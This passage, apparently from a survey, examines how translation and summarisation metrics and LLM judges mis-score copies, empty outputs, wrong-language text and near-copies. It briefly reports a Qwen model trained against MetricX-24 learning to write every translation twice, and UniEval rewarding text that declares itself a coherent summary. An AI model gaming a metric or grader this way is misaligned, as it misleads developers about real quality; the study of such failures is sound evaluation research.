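A language filter can keep wrong-language candidates out of a selection, but it doesn't change how the metric scores them. Some groups have tried to correct the scores themselves by adding artificial bad translations to the training data, and others by combining the metric with a language identifier. More recently, researchers have replaced the trained metric with a large language model, which can be given the name of the requested language and can explain its reasons before it gives a score.

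### Artificial bad translations in the training data

If metrics misjudge rare errors because their training data contains so few of them, the obvious remedy is to generate more examples. Juraska and colleagues did this for MetricX-24, which predicts a penalty from 0 to 25. They used a program to generate seven kinds of example and set the penalties themselves, so the examples needed no human ratings.

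| Artificial output | How they made it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | no text at all | 25 |
| Gibberish | random words taken from the references | 25 |
| Unrelated | the reference for another sentence, in the same language and of similar length | 25 |
| Doubled | a translation written twice | 25 |
| Shortened | a translation with a sentence removed, or with 20 to 80 percent of its words cut from the end | 5 to 25 |
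| No final punctuation | the reference without its last punctuation mark | 1 |
| Copy of the reference | the reference itself | 0 |

The examples added to MetricX-24's training data include copies of the reference, which teach the metric to give a perfect match a perfect score. After training on these examples, MetricX-24 almost always ranked an empty output below a real translation, but it got no better at penalising missing punctuation.

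The method only works for errors that the developers think of. The list omits source copies, translations into the wrong language and near-copies of the reference with one wrong name. In *Remedy-R*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) scored the unusual outputs in MSLC24 with several metrics, and MetricX-24 generally gave higher penalties to the errors on the list. When it had a reference, it gave unrelated sentences an average penalty of 24.2, close to the 25 it was trained to give. The average was 12.6 for source copies and only 3.1 for fluent translations into the wrong language.

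Empty outputs are the exception, with an average penalty of only 9.6 even though they were in the training data. Some MSLC24 items are single words or punctuation marks, so little is missing when the output is empty, but this can't fully explain the small penalty because Knowles and colleagues also saw middling to high scores for missing sentences. XCOMET was also trained on artificial examples of empty or invented translations, according to Tan and colleagues. It still gave empty outputs an average score of 73.8 out of 100 and source copies 82.0.

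A metric can miss an error that was in its training data if the error appears in a slightly different form. MetricX-24 had learned to give doubled translations the worst score, but the small Qwen model that Liu and colleagues trained against it still learned to write every translation twice. The Qwen model's outputs may have been formatted differently from the artificial examples in the metric's training data, which had only a space between the two copies.

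Developers therefore tend to add examples to fix one fault at a time. The model card for a later release, *MetricX-24 (XXL)*, describes another kind of example, perfect translations of multi-sentence passages, which are meant to reduce a bias against long translations when the source or reference is also long.

Wrong-language examples would be harder to add because the right penalty depends on the language requested. A reference-free metric without language labels would receive the same source and output with contradictory penalties, and could at best learn their average. MetricX-25 has language labels, and training it on examples where the label and text don't match would directly test whether such labels can work.

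### Multiplying the score by a language check

A separate program can check the language instead. Zouhar and colleagues recommend running a language identifier over the outputs before averaging, and setting the COMET score to zero for any output in an unexpected language:

gated score = COMET score, if the output is in the requested language

gated score = 0, otherwise

They also recommend giving empty outputs a score of zero and checking the scores against BLEU or chrF. Scoring wrong-language outputs zero makes the error visible in a system's average. When one in ten outputs that should be in Ukrainian is in Russian, COMET-22's average falls from 0.832 to 0.749 with this rule, but barely changes without it.

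Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, tested a softer version while building a translation system at Meta for more than 1,600 languages. They multiplied each score by the confidence of GlotLID, a language identifier, that the output was in the requested language:

adjusted score = score × confidence

This requires a scale on which 0 is the worst score, so they first converted MetricX's penalty M to 1 − √(M/25). A penalty of 4, for example, becomes 0.6. They then measured how well the scores agreed with human ratings in 144 translation directions, using Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical. BLASER 3 in the table is their own reference-free metric.

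| Metric | Compares the output with | Correlation, score alone | Correlation, adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | source | 0.316 | 0.391 |
| COMETKiwi | source | 0.349 | 0.399 |
| MetricX | source | 0.370 | 0.419 |
| BLASER 3 | source | 0.474 | 0.523 |
| XCOMET | source and reference | 0.450 | 0.478 |
| MetricX | source and reference | 0.481 | 0.505 |
| BLEURT | reference | 0.486 | 0.481 |
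| chrF++ | reference | 0.414 | 0.404 |

All seven reference-free metrics in the comparison improved, by 0.049 to 0.075. XCOMET and MetricX improved by about half as much or less when they also had a reference, which contains some evidence of the requested language. chrF++ got slightly worse. It already gives low scores to text in the wrong language, so the multiplication probably added little except the language identifier's mistakes.

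Nearly all the gain came from translation into languages with little training text. Alastruey and colleagues call a language high-resource if it has at least 50 million sentences with translations, and low-resource otherwise. The next table shows the correlation of the best metric of each type.

| Translation | Directions | Source only: alone | Source only: adjusted | Reference only: alone | Reference only: adjusted |
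|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High- to high-resource | 34 | 0.619 | 0.615 | 0.588 | 0.569 |
| Low- to high-resource | 36 | 0.517 | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.573 |
| High- to low-resource | 32 | 0.320 | 0.470 | 0.446 | 0.453 |
| Low- to low-resource | 42 | 0.436 | 0.489 | 0.453 | 0.473 |

Systems seldom produce the wrong language when the requested one is high-resource, so the adjustment has little to correct there and sometimes makes the metric slightly worse. For translation from high- to low-resource languages, it raised the best source-only metric from 0.320 to 0.470, putting it ahead of the best reference-only metric. The reference seems to have helped so much in those directions mostly because it showed which language the user wanted, as Alastruey and colleagues also suggest.

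Both methods depend on the language identifier, but they fail in different ways. Suppose two correct Spanish translations score 0.80 and 0.70, and the identifier is 60 percent confident that the better one is in Spanish and 95 percent confident about the other. Multiplication gives 0.48 and 0.67, which reverses their order. The gate would leave both scores unchanged, but if the identifier mistook the better translation for Catalan, its score would drop to zero. The gate would also have given zero to the nine correct Indonesian documents that WMT's identifier mistook for Malay. Alastruey and colleagues tested only multiplication, so their results don't show which method does less damage.

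Knowles and colleagues warn that the check is risky for low-resource languages, which often lack good identifiers. Those are also the languages into which systems most often translate wrongly. The results from Omnilingual MT suggest that GlotLID is good enough to help there on average, but the adjusted score could still be worse for some languages, so it makes sense to test the identifier on known good translations first.

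A language check also can't distinguish between varieties of a language. English to Egyptian Arabic had one of the lowest correlations in the study, partly because the human raters penalised translations into Modern Standard Arabic and no metric did. A language check doesn't catch wrong words in the right language either. One system translated a Swedish sentence about a cucumber as "One of the tomatoes grew bigger." Under the rating guidelines, a translation that gets crucial information wrong should receive a 2 on a five-point scale, but the automatic metrics scored this one higher.

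### Naming the language to a general-purpose model

A metric like MetricX-25 has to learn from rated examples what a language label means, whereas a general-purpose language model can already recognize German and may need only an instruction to assess a translation into German. GEMBA-ESA takes the second approach. It prompts GPT-4 to mark the errors in a translation and then give a score out of 100.

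The language name in GEMBA-ESA's prompt may explain its perfect record with German and Spanish in MSLC24. Its averages in Tan and colleagues' results also look sensible, at 14.3 for text in the wrong language and 11.1 for source copies. XCOMET averaged 85.7 and 82.0, even with a reference. GEMBA-ESA's advantage can't be attributed to the language name alone, because it uses GPT-4, which is also far larger than XCOMET and was trained differently. Running the same prompt without the language name would separate the effect of the name from that of the model.

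Naming the language also doesn't remove every odd result. GEMBA-ESA gave empty outputs an average score of 14.0, probably because of the occasional top scores that Knowles and colleagues noticed. If all the scores were 0 or 100, an average of 14 would mean about one empty output in seven was rated perfect. A developer can easily prevent this by scoring empty outputs as zero without running the model.

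Coarse scores are harder to fix. GEMBA-ESA uses only a limited set of values, and Knowles and colleagues found that it gave all the weak systems in their test very similar averages. chrF distinguished these systems clearly. A team building its first system for a low-resource language may therefore be unable to tell from GEMBA-ESA whether this week's poor translations are better than last week's.

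### Graders that write their reasons first

Remedy-R, the metric that Tan and colleagues developed, writes a short analysis of a translation's accuracy, fluency and completeness before it gives a score from 0 to 100. They trained it by reinforcement learning from about 60,000 pairs of translations that professional translators had rated for WMT in 2020, all from English to German or Chinese to English. For each pair, the model wrote its analysis and scored both translations. The reward was

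reward = 1 − βψ, if the two scores were in the same order as the human ratings

reward = 0, otherwise

Here ψ grows with the distance between the model's scores and the human ones, and β sets how much that distance matters. Without this term, scores of 100 and 99 would earn full reward even if the raters had given 100 and 0. The model was trained without labels marking which words were wrong, examples of good analyses, or artificial bad translations.

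Tan and colleagues trained their metric in three sizes, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The table shows how often each metric agreed with human raters about pairs of translations in WMT's 2022 data, allowing for ties, and its average scores on the unusual outputs. Every metric except GEMBA-ESA was given a reference translation. COMET-22 has two figures in the WMT column because Tan and colleagues list two versions of it.

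| Metric | Agreement with raters, percent | Empty | Source copy | Wrong language | Mixed languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 54.5 and 57.3 | 57.0 | 69.9 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| XCOMET | – | 73.8 | 82.0 | 85.7 | 71.8 |
| GEMBA-ESA | – | 14.0 | 11.1 | 14.3 | 18.1 |
| Remedy-R 7B | 54.8 | 1.0 | 76.9 | 43.7 | 60.6 |
| Remedy-R 14B | 56.0 | 0.0 | 11.4 | 14.6 | 37.6 |
| Remedy-R 32B | 55.2 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 46.0 |

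The largest model gives near-zero scores to empty outputs, copied source text and text in the wrong language, and a middling score to a mixture, as most users would want.

It is less clear that the reasoning is responsible. The 7B model also writes an analysis first, but it gave source copies 76.9 with a reference and 90.4 without one, and the latter is worse than XCOMET's 82.0. The 32B model's size must therefore be at least part of the reason it avoids this mistake. The training prompt, which names both languages and includes an instruction to penalise untranslated text, could also account for some of the improvement. A version with the same prompt and training but no written analysis would show how much the reasoning contributes.

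These averages also don't show whether a metric ranks a bad output below a good one. COMET-22 seldom scores anything near zero, whereas Remedy-R often uses the bottom of its scale, so COMET-22's 57.0 for an empty output is less alarming than it looks. The same explanation doesn't work for XCOMET's 85.7 for wrong-language text, since XCOMET gave unrelated sentences only 20.3. The set is also small, and the origin of the source copies is unclear, because Knowles and colleagues don't list them among the contents of MSLC24.

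Remedy-R's written analyses can be wrong even when the score seems reasonable. Tan and colleagues give an example for an English comment about buying "fewer things that are more expensive" so that the people who make them can earn a living wage. The German translation has "weniger teure Dinge", which a reader could easily take to mean "less expensive things", nearly the opposite. Remedy-R found two other errors and gave a score of 65, but didn't mention this one. GPT-4o-mini rated how well such analyses fit the source and the translation. Its average ratings for the three sizes of Remedy-R ranged from 77 to 80 out of 100, but GPT-4o-mini is itself a language model and was the only rater.

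Generating all this text means each score takes more computation than one from COMET. Tan and colleagues also improved agreement on individual sentences by scoring each translation several times and averaging. They suspect that much of this gain is an artefact, because averaging turns whole-number scores into fractional ones and the agreement measure favours finer-grained scores.

Other evidence suggests that a strong model may not need to reason at length. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) tried six kinds of prompt and several commercial models for WMT's 2026 evaluation task, and kept only prompts that separated good from bad translations better than CometKiwi and XCOMET did. Among the combinations that performed about equally well, they chose the cheapest and fastest. Their main entry prompts GPT-5.4 for a score with its reasoning turned off, without asking it to identify errors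 or justify the score. Grading the 2026 test set took 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens. However, they tuned the prompt on ordinary translations, so its success on those doesn't show how it would score a copy of the source text.

### What language-model graders still get wrong

Language models don't always use the source well when they grade translations. Huang and others (2024) found in *Lost in the Source Language* that giving the models a reference made their grading more accurate, while adding the source sometimes made it less accurate.

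The 2023 results from ACES are more mixed for GEMBA-MQM, which also uses GPT-4 and has no reference. On sentences that give a reason, such as the one about the broken air conditioner, including the reason in the source raised its τ by 1.107, more than twice the gain of any other metric Amrhein and colleagues tested. Some of the gain may come from ties, since without the reason both outputs contain the same kind of unsupported addition.

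On items where a word in the source decides between two readings, such as the German word for a female baker, GEMBA-MQM averaged −0.047, compared with 0.555 for COMETKiwi. GEMBA-MQM was right on 66 to 86 percent of the items with a woman in the source but on only 12 to 15 percent of those with a man. GPT-4 probably also preferred the version with the woman, because ties would lower both sets of figures and don't easily explain such a large difference. It could use a reason stated in a whole clause but was much less reliable when the clue was a grammatical ending. GPT-4 is now old, and these results may not hold for its successors.

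Remedy-R shows that giving a metric a reference translation can reduce one failure while worsening another. The reference lowered the average score for source copies from 90.4 to 76.9 in the 7B model and from 28.1 to 11.4 in the 14B model. But it raised the average for wrong-language text at all three model sizes, from 33.2 to 43.7 in the 7B model. A fluent translation into the wrong language means the same as the reference, which may be why the 7B model scored it higher. In the 32B model, the reference barely changed either average.

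Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, tried to control what GPT-4.1-mini focuses on by splitting the evaluation into three prompts. In one, the model checks the translation against the source for accuracy errors, including untranslated text. In another, it sees only the translation and checks fluency. In the last, it sees the whole translated document and checks whether names and terms stay consistent. Each error gets a severity from 1 to 4, and the score is the negative of the summed severities.

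Using separate accuracy and fluency prompts should make leftover source words easier to catch, because the model could find them with either prompt. But summing the error severities could favor an output that is entirely in the wrong language. If the model marks the whole text as one error of severity 4, the output scores −4, while a translation in the right language with errors of severity 2 and 3 scores −5. The metric would then repeat the mistake that learned metrics make with Spanish and Catalan, unless the prompts led the model to mark the fault more than once.

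In FACET's ranking of the 2026 systems, human translations made by correcting machine output had an average rank of 1.3, ahead of every system, while those written from scratch had an average rank of 13.3. In the two language pairs with both kinds, Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese, the corrected version came first and the one from scratch 15th. Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. The corrected translations may be more polished, or the model may be more tolerant of translations that keep close to the structure of the source. The second would be a milder form of the bias that leads reference-free metrics to overrate copied text. Human ratings would be needed to tell which explanation is right, but WMT hadn't released them when Kim and colleagues wrote the paper.

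### Have the metrics improved?

Amrhein and colleagues ran ACES again in 2023 and found the same three problems as the year before. Metrics neglected the source, relied on the reference's words, and used encoders that seem to hide differences between languages. Some metrics had improved since 2022 and others had got worse. Even those with a better overall score usually scored lower in some category.

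The main improvement was on full source copies, which many of the reference-free metrics submitted in 2023 handled better, although none matched the near-perfect results of the best ones from 2022. The 33 metrics still did poorly on wrong-language outputs, with an average τ of −0.069, or 47 percent correct. Amrhein and colleagues advised developers to combine metrics of different designs, so that one could make up for another's weaknesses.

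By 2025 the field had moved further towards language models. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that large language models did well at ranking whole systems, while older reference-based metrics did better on individual segments. A metric that ranks systems well may therefore still be a poor choice for picking the best of several translations. Metrics in the shared task also often failed to detect output in the wrong language, even when they had a reference in the right one, as Alastruey and colleagues point out.

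For 2026, WMT organised its challenge sets as a contest in three rounds. Participants called breakers each submitted up to a million tokens of examples that they expected metrics to get wrong. The organisers mixed these into the ordinary test data for the builders' metrics to score, then returned the scores to the breakers for analysis. One task is to identify error-free segments, which allows a simpler test than ACES does, because a metric fails if it labels a source copy error-free, regardless of how it would have scored an alternative translation. The papers on Pterodactyl and FACET appeared before the official results, so neither can report how well its grader agreed with people on the 2026 data.

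Better average agreement with human raters is weak evidence that any of these faults has been fixed. Agreement on sentence pairs differs by little more than one percentage point across the three sizes of Remedy-R, but their average scores for source copies range from 76.9 down to 2.8. The 32B model agrees with raters on fewer pairs than the better version of COMET-22 (55.2 against 57.3 percent), so a developer who chose by sentence-level agreement would pick COMET-22, even though the 32B model is far more reliable on copies and empty outputs.

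How much a metric's fault affects its average correlation depends on the translations in the test. In the Omnilingual MT data, the language check lowered the best source-only correlation by 0.004 for translation between high-resource languages and raised it by 0.150 for translation from high- to low-resource ones. The fault was present in both groups, but only the second contained enough wrong-language output to make it visible in the average.

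## The same failures in summarisation and open-ended text

Neural metrics, including some used for translation, also grade summaries, answers to questions and free-form writing. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, found evidence that reference-free metrics for summaries and dialogue may rely on word overlap, length and perplexity (a measure of how well a language model predicts a text). These correlations suggest a weakness, but confirming it requires deliberately flawed texts like those in ACES.

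### Damaging good text on purpose

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) damages human-written English text and compares each metric's average score before and after. A metric fails if the damaged texts score at least as high on average as the originals. When the damage is applied at several strengths, the average must fall with each increase. Because the test uses averages, a metric can pass while misjudging many individual texts, so these results aren't comparable with the shares of correct choices in ACES.

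The summarisation tests used 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Each article's original summary was damaged, and ten other human summaries served as references. The tests on open-ended text used 1,000 damaged Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens each. BLEU passed all of the similar tests on translations.

*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) uses language models to write the damaged texts, at six levels of damage from 0 to 5. This allows subtler errors, but the test works only if the model does more damage at each level. A language model doesn't guarantee that, whereas a program that cuts 20 percent of a text always removes more than one that cuts 10 percent.

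### A news article as its own summary

In summarisation, the equivalent of copying the source is submitting the whole article as its own summary. The table shows average scores for the human summaries and the copied articles. Higher scores are better for every metric, but the metrics use different scales.

| Metric | Human summary | Copied article |
|---|---|---|
| UniEval, overall | 0.864 | 0.920 |
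| BARTScore, faithfulness | −1.376 | −0.368 |
| BERTScore, recall | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| BERTScore, F | 0.223 | 0.065 |
| COMET | −0.575 | −0.584 |
| COMET-QE | 0.059 | 0.048 |

UniEval asks a language model yes-or-no questions about a summary's coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and scores it by the probability of "Yes". The faithfulness version of BARTScore uses BART, another language model, to calculate how predictable the summary is from the article:

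score = (1/n) Σ log P(token i | article, earlier tokens)

When the summary repeats the article, BART can predict each token from the matching text in the article. The two scores in the table correspond to a typical probability per token of about 25 percent for the human summaries and 69 percent for the copies. Dividing by n, the number of tokens, removes any penalty for length. Without this division, the copies score far lower than the human summaries (−166.25 against −82.95), but He and colleagues point out that the metric would then favour summaries that are too short.

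BERTScore's recall rises because each word of the reference can be matched closely to a word anywhere in a whole article. Its F score passes because it also includes precision, which falls sharply. COMET barely passes, with a difference of 0.009.

A source sentence left in a translation is usually an error, but a good summary can consist entirely of sentences taken from the article. Even a copy of the whole article is factually consistent with it. He et al. accept that copying doesn't reduce the four qualities UniEval rates. However, UniEval's relevance score rose from 0.781 to 0.869, which is hard to defend if relevance means keeping to the important points. They recommend checking the length as well, because a full copy is no shorter than the article.

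Copying the source text is clearly an error when the summary has to be in another language. In *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) asked language models to summarise customer reviews in one of 14 languages. In 86.3 percent of the examples, none of the reviews was in the requested language. Two EuroLLM models often copied the reviews instead of summarising them, and CommandR7B wrote Polish instead of Czech. A length check could miss the copying if the reviews were short, but a language identifier would catch most of it.

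### Truncated, repeated and random text

The truncation test by He and colleagues checks whether a metric lowers a summary's score when the summary stops halfway and so loses information. BERTScore's F, ROUGE (a family of formulas that count words shared with a reference summary), UniEval's overall score and three of the four versions of BARTScore failed it.

For BERTScore, they traced the failure to its precision. Suppose a full summary has a precision and recall of 0.60, so F is also 0.60. Cutting the end might lower recall to 0.52 but raise precision to 0.72, because the remaining words match the references better. F is then

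2 × 0.72 × 0.52 / (0.72 + 0.52) = 0.60

and the loss disappears. He and colleagues suspect that different summaries of the same article agree more at the start than at the end. On single-sentence translations, every metric passed, perhaps because the two human translations were so alike that any missing words stood out. Truncation is therefore a weakness that a test on single sentences can miss.

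Open-ended text has no source or reference to compare each output with, so MAUVE compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones. It represents each text by the vector of its last token, usually taken from GPT-2, where that vector mostly reflects nearby words. He et al. replaced ten tokens in each paragraph with random ones. The score fell from 0.961 to 0.005 when the random tokens were at the end, but only to 0.898 when they were in the middle and 0.949 when they were at the start. With vectors from RoBERTa, it fell to 0.100 or lower in all three positions.

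Metrics based on perplexity failed differently. They measure only how easy each next word is to predict, so repetitive or meaningless text can score well. He et al. strung together common four-word phrases at random, producing text such as "in the middle of the site of the". When they used only the ten most common phrases, GPT-2 gave this text an average score of −4.5, better than the −25.6 it gave real Wikipedia paragraphs. Adding 30 copies of a paragraph's last four tokens also improved its score, from −21.8 to −8.1.

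UniEval also gave high scores to texts that weren't summaries. One began "Answer: Yes, this is a really coherent and consistent summary" and added that it was relevant. It scored 0.905, compared with 0.864 for the human summaries. Adding the same text before a summary of a different article raised that summary's score from 0.563 to 0.666. ROUGE-L, a simple measure of shared words, gave the fake summary 0.126 and real ones 0.286, so it would have caught the fake.

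### Entailment instead of similarity

BERTScore gives high scores to similar texts, but similar texts can state different facts. Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, give the example of "5 Ukrainian soldiers wounded in Russia" as a translation of a sentence about 50,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine. They propose scoring texts with natural language inference (NLI) models, which take a premise and a hypothesis and estimate the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis (e), contradicts it (c) or does neither (n), where e + c + n = 1.

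A translation should mean the same as its reference, so each should entail the other. A summary leaves things out, so the article should entail the summary, but the summary can't entail the article. After trying 15 combinations of formula and direction, Chen and Eger settled on these for summaries:

score with a reference = e − c, with the summary as premise and the reference as hypothesis

score without a reference = −c, with the article as premise and the summary as hypothesis

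Their test uses errors similar to the scrambled sentences and wrong names in ACES. A metric has to score a paraphrase of a text above a near-copy with one error. In an example from the translation half, trade has grown to more than "$100 billion a year" in the reference, "one hundred billion dollars" in the paraphrase and "$814 billion" in the near-copy. Nine of the 12 kinds of error change the content, such as a wrong name or an added negation, and the other three affect fluency. The summarisation half has about 199 items of each kind.

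The table shows how often each metric chose correctly. The last column is for a separate set of summaries that contain real factual errors and were not designed to resemble the source. NLI-R and NLI-D are Chen and Eger's metrics, based on two different NLI models.

| Metric | Compares the summary with | Near-copies with an error, percent correct | Real errors, percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | reference | 18.5 | – |
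| BERTScore | reference | 59.8 | – |
| BARTScore, F | reference | 78.8 | – |
| NLI-D | reference | 80.6 | – |
| NLI-R | reference | 86.4 | – |
| SUPERT | article | 29.6 | 66.8 |
| BARTScore, faithfulness | article | 42.7 | 79.6 |
| NLI-D | article | 62.4 | 88.5 |
| NLI-R | article | 72.0 | 86.6 |

The bias towards familiar wording also appears outside translation. ROUGE scored the wrong text higher four times out of five, and BERTScore did little better than chance. NLI-R did much better, but part of its advantage may come from its training data, which includes examples that people wrote to fool NLI models. NLI-D, which was trained without such examples, beat BARTScore by less than two points when both used a reference. On real errors, NLI-R's lead over BARTScore shrank from 29 points to 7, probably because the wrong summaries had less of an advantage in wording.

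Chen and Eger also mixed the two kinds of metric, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1:

combined score = w × NLI score + (1 − w) × existing score

For summaries, giving the NLI model a weight of 0.8 worked best. This improved both the existing metrics' accuracy on the adversarial test and their agreement with human ratings by about 25 to 30 percent. For translation, the best weights were 0.2 to 0.3, which improved accuracy on the adversarial test by 14 to 16 percent and agreement with human ratings by 5 to 6 percent.

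An NLI model still misses a lot. NLI-R's ranking of summarisation systems had a correlation of only 0.147 with human ratings of coherence, compared with 0.618 for BERTScore. For factual consistency, NLI-R did better, with 0.632 against BERTScore's 0.221. In the translation half of the test, the NLI metrics performed mostly at chance on spelling, grammar and word order. Long articles are another problem, because NLI models learn mainly from short sentences. Splitting the article into sentences didn't help. An existing method that does this was right on 53 percent of the near-copies, compared with 72 percent for NLI-R on the whole article.

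The formulas themselves have two weaknesses. The formula −c doesn't penalise an invented detail that the article neither entails nor contradicts. The reference-based formula should give a high score to a copy of the whole article, because the article entails any accurate summary of itself. None of the 12 kinds of error is a full copy, so the test doesn't show whether this happens in practice.

### Language models as judges

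In *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025) compared language models that grade text, often called judges, with older metrics in six Indian languages. They used 2,571 summaries and 2,604 translations that native speakers had rated.

XCOMET's correlation with the human ratings was about 0.3 for translations but between −0.03 and 0 for every quality of the summaries, so a metric that does well on translation won't necessarily do well on summaries. COMET did better on summaries, at 0.20 to 0.25. The LLM judges agreed with people best overall, but on faithfulness GPT-4.1 only narrowly beat a version of ROUGE, by 0.263 to 0.258. Kulkarni and colleagues had picked that version from 48 by its results on the same data, which inflates its score. They also deliberately damaged texts, for example by swapping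 names or removing a key sentence, but they reported the effects only for COMET, ROUGE and BERTScore, and didn't test copied articles or text in the wrong language.

The WMT25 task tested judges on cross-lingual summaries and on open-ended requests, such as writing a news report about a new shopping complex. The judges rated each response from 1 to 7 on the same qualities as the human raters. The table shows how often three of the judges agreed with people about which of two systems was better, and which of two responses to the same prompt was better. When two responses are compared, the verdict can also be "equally good", so chance agreement is below 50 percent.

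| Judge | Open-ended: systems | Open-ended: responses | Summaries: systems | Summaries: responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 57 | 91 | 51 |
| Command A | 93 | 57 | 91 | 50 |
| Mistral 7B | 55 | 45 | 71 | 37 |

As with translation metrics, good judges rank systems well but are much less reliable on individual texts. These figures also leave out the worst failures. Before the human raters started, Kocmi and colleagues dropped the two models that copied reviews and the one that wrote in Polish, so the judges were never tested against human ratings on those models.

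*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares judges with people on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Ten of its 12 judges favoured the longer response more often than people did. This bias could lead judges to favour a copied article, but it is only indirect evidence about copying because a longer response can be original and useful.

### Answers in the wrong language

Milder language errors remained in the WMT25 summaries. The raters gave their lowest marks for naturalness, often because a model had used the wrong language or dialect or left quotations untranslated. As a judge, GPT-4.1 agreed with the raters on naturalness in 51 percent of comparisons, but this figure covers all the summaries, so it doesn't show how GPT-4.1 treated those errors.

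*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) deliberately varied the language, giving four judges pairs of answers in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. In each pair, one answer was objectively better. All four judges were most accurate in English. Gemini was right 87.8 percent of the time in English, 83.7 percent in Chinese and 82.9 percent with the mixture. Switching away from English reversed 10.7 to 14.4 percent of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the change. When one answer was in English and the other had the same meaning in Chinese, every judge that didn't declare a tie chose the Chinese answer more often.

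In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), eight evaluators scored matching answers in 23 languages, and the scores were biased towards lower-resource languages. Judges can also be less reliable in some languages than in others. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists a study in which judges that scored answers one at a time had particularly low agreement with human judgements of Bengali and Odia answers.

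Most of these experiments treat an answer's language as something the judge should ignore. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), for example, has judges choose between an English answer and one in another language, either of which may be correct, and counts how often they choose correctly. A judge that ignored language would be ideal for this test, but it would not notice if someone asked for Spanish and received Catalan. Measuring that failure requires a prompt that states the language, a good answer in that language and an equally good answer in another.

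How a judge should score a wrong-language answer also depends on the purpose of the evaluation, which developers write into the prompt. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), the prompt includes an instruction not to penalise an answer in another language if the central fact is right, so a separate label has to record whether the language was correct. Under a prompt in *Task-Preserving Multilingual Instruction Tuning for Open-Ended QA in WMT 2026 MIST* (2026), an answer written mainly in the wrong language scores 2, one step above empty or unusable text. The first prompt suits a study of factual knowledge and the second suits a product that has to reply in the user's language, though a judge may not follow either prompt.

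### Wrong answers in the reference's words

A factual question often has a reference answer, and giving it to the judge usually helps. In one study listed in the review of multilingual judges, agreement with people (measured by kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.69 to 0.75 with reference answers and 0.63 to 0.68 without them. But a reference answer also makes possible the failure that ACES and MENLI found in metrics.

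*Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) checked 100 verdicts by a judge that compared answers with the correct one. The judge accepted every correct answer, and 98.89 percent of the answers it accepted were correct. It matched "NBA Development League" to the NBA G League, for instance. This shows that the judge tolerates different wording, but the danger is that it accepts a wrong answer worded like the correct one. The sample also contained few wrong answers. That precision fits 89 correct answers out of 90 accepted, which would leave only 11 wrong answers among the 100.

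The judge that ignored the response language, a fairly small model with 14 billion parameters, performed worse. It too received a reference answer, and in a pilot with 1,440 responses its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect answers) was 77.4 percent. This figure doesn't show whether wrong answers that resembled the reference caused more of its mistakes than other wrong answers did.

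Chen and Eger's design would test whether a judge relies on wording. If the reference is "The bridge opened in Leeds in 1911", the judge could grade two answers, "1911, Leeds" and "The bridge opened in Leeds in 1921". A judge that relied on wording would favour the second, even though its year is wrong. The test should include many correct answers with unusual wording, since a judge could otherwise pass by marking down any answer that resembles the reference.

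This test doesn't work for open-ended requests, because two news reports about the same shopping complex can both be good without sharing a sentence. The WMT25 judges scored such responses without a reference, so the request was the only text they could compare a response with. The closest equivalent test would be to give them a response that repeats the request.
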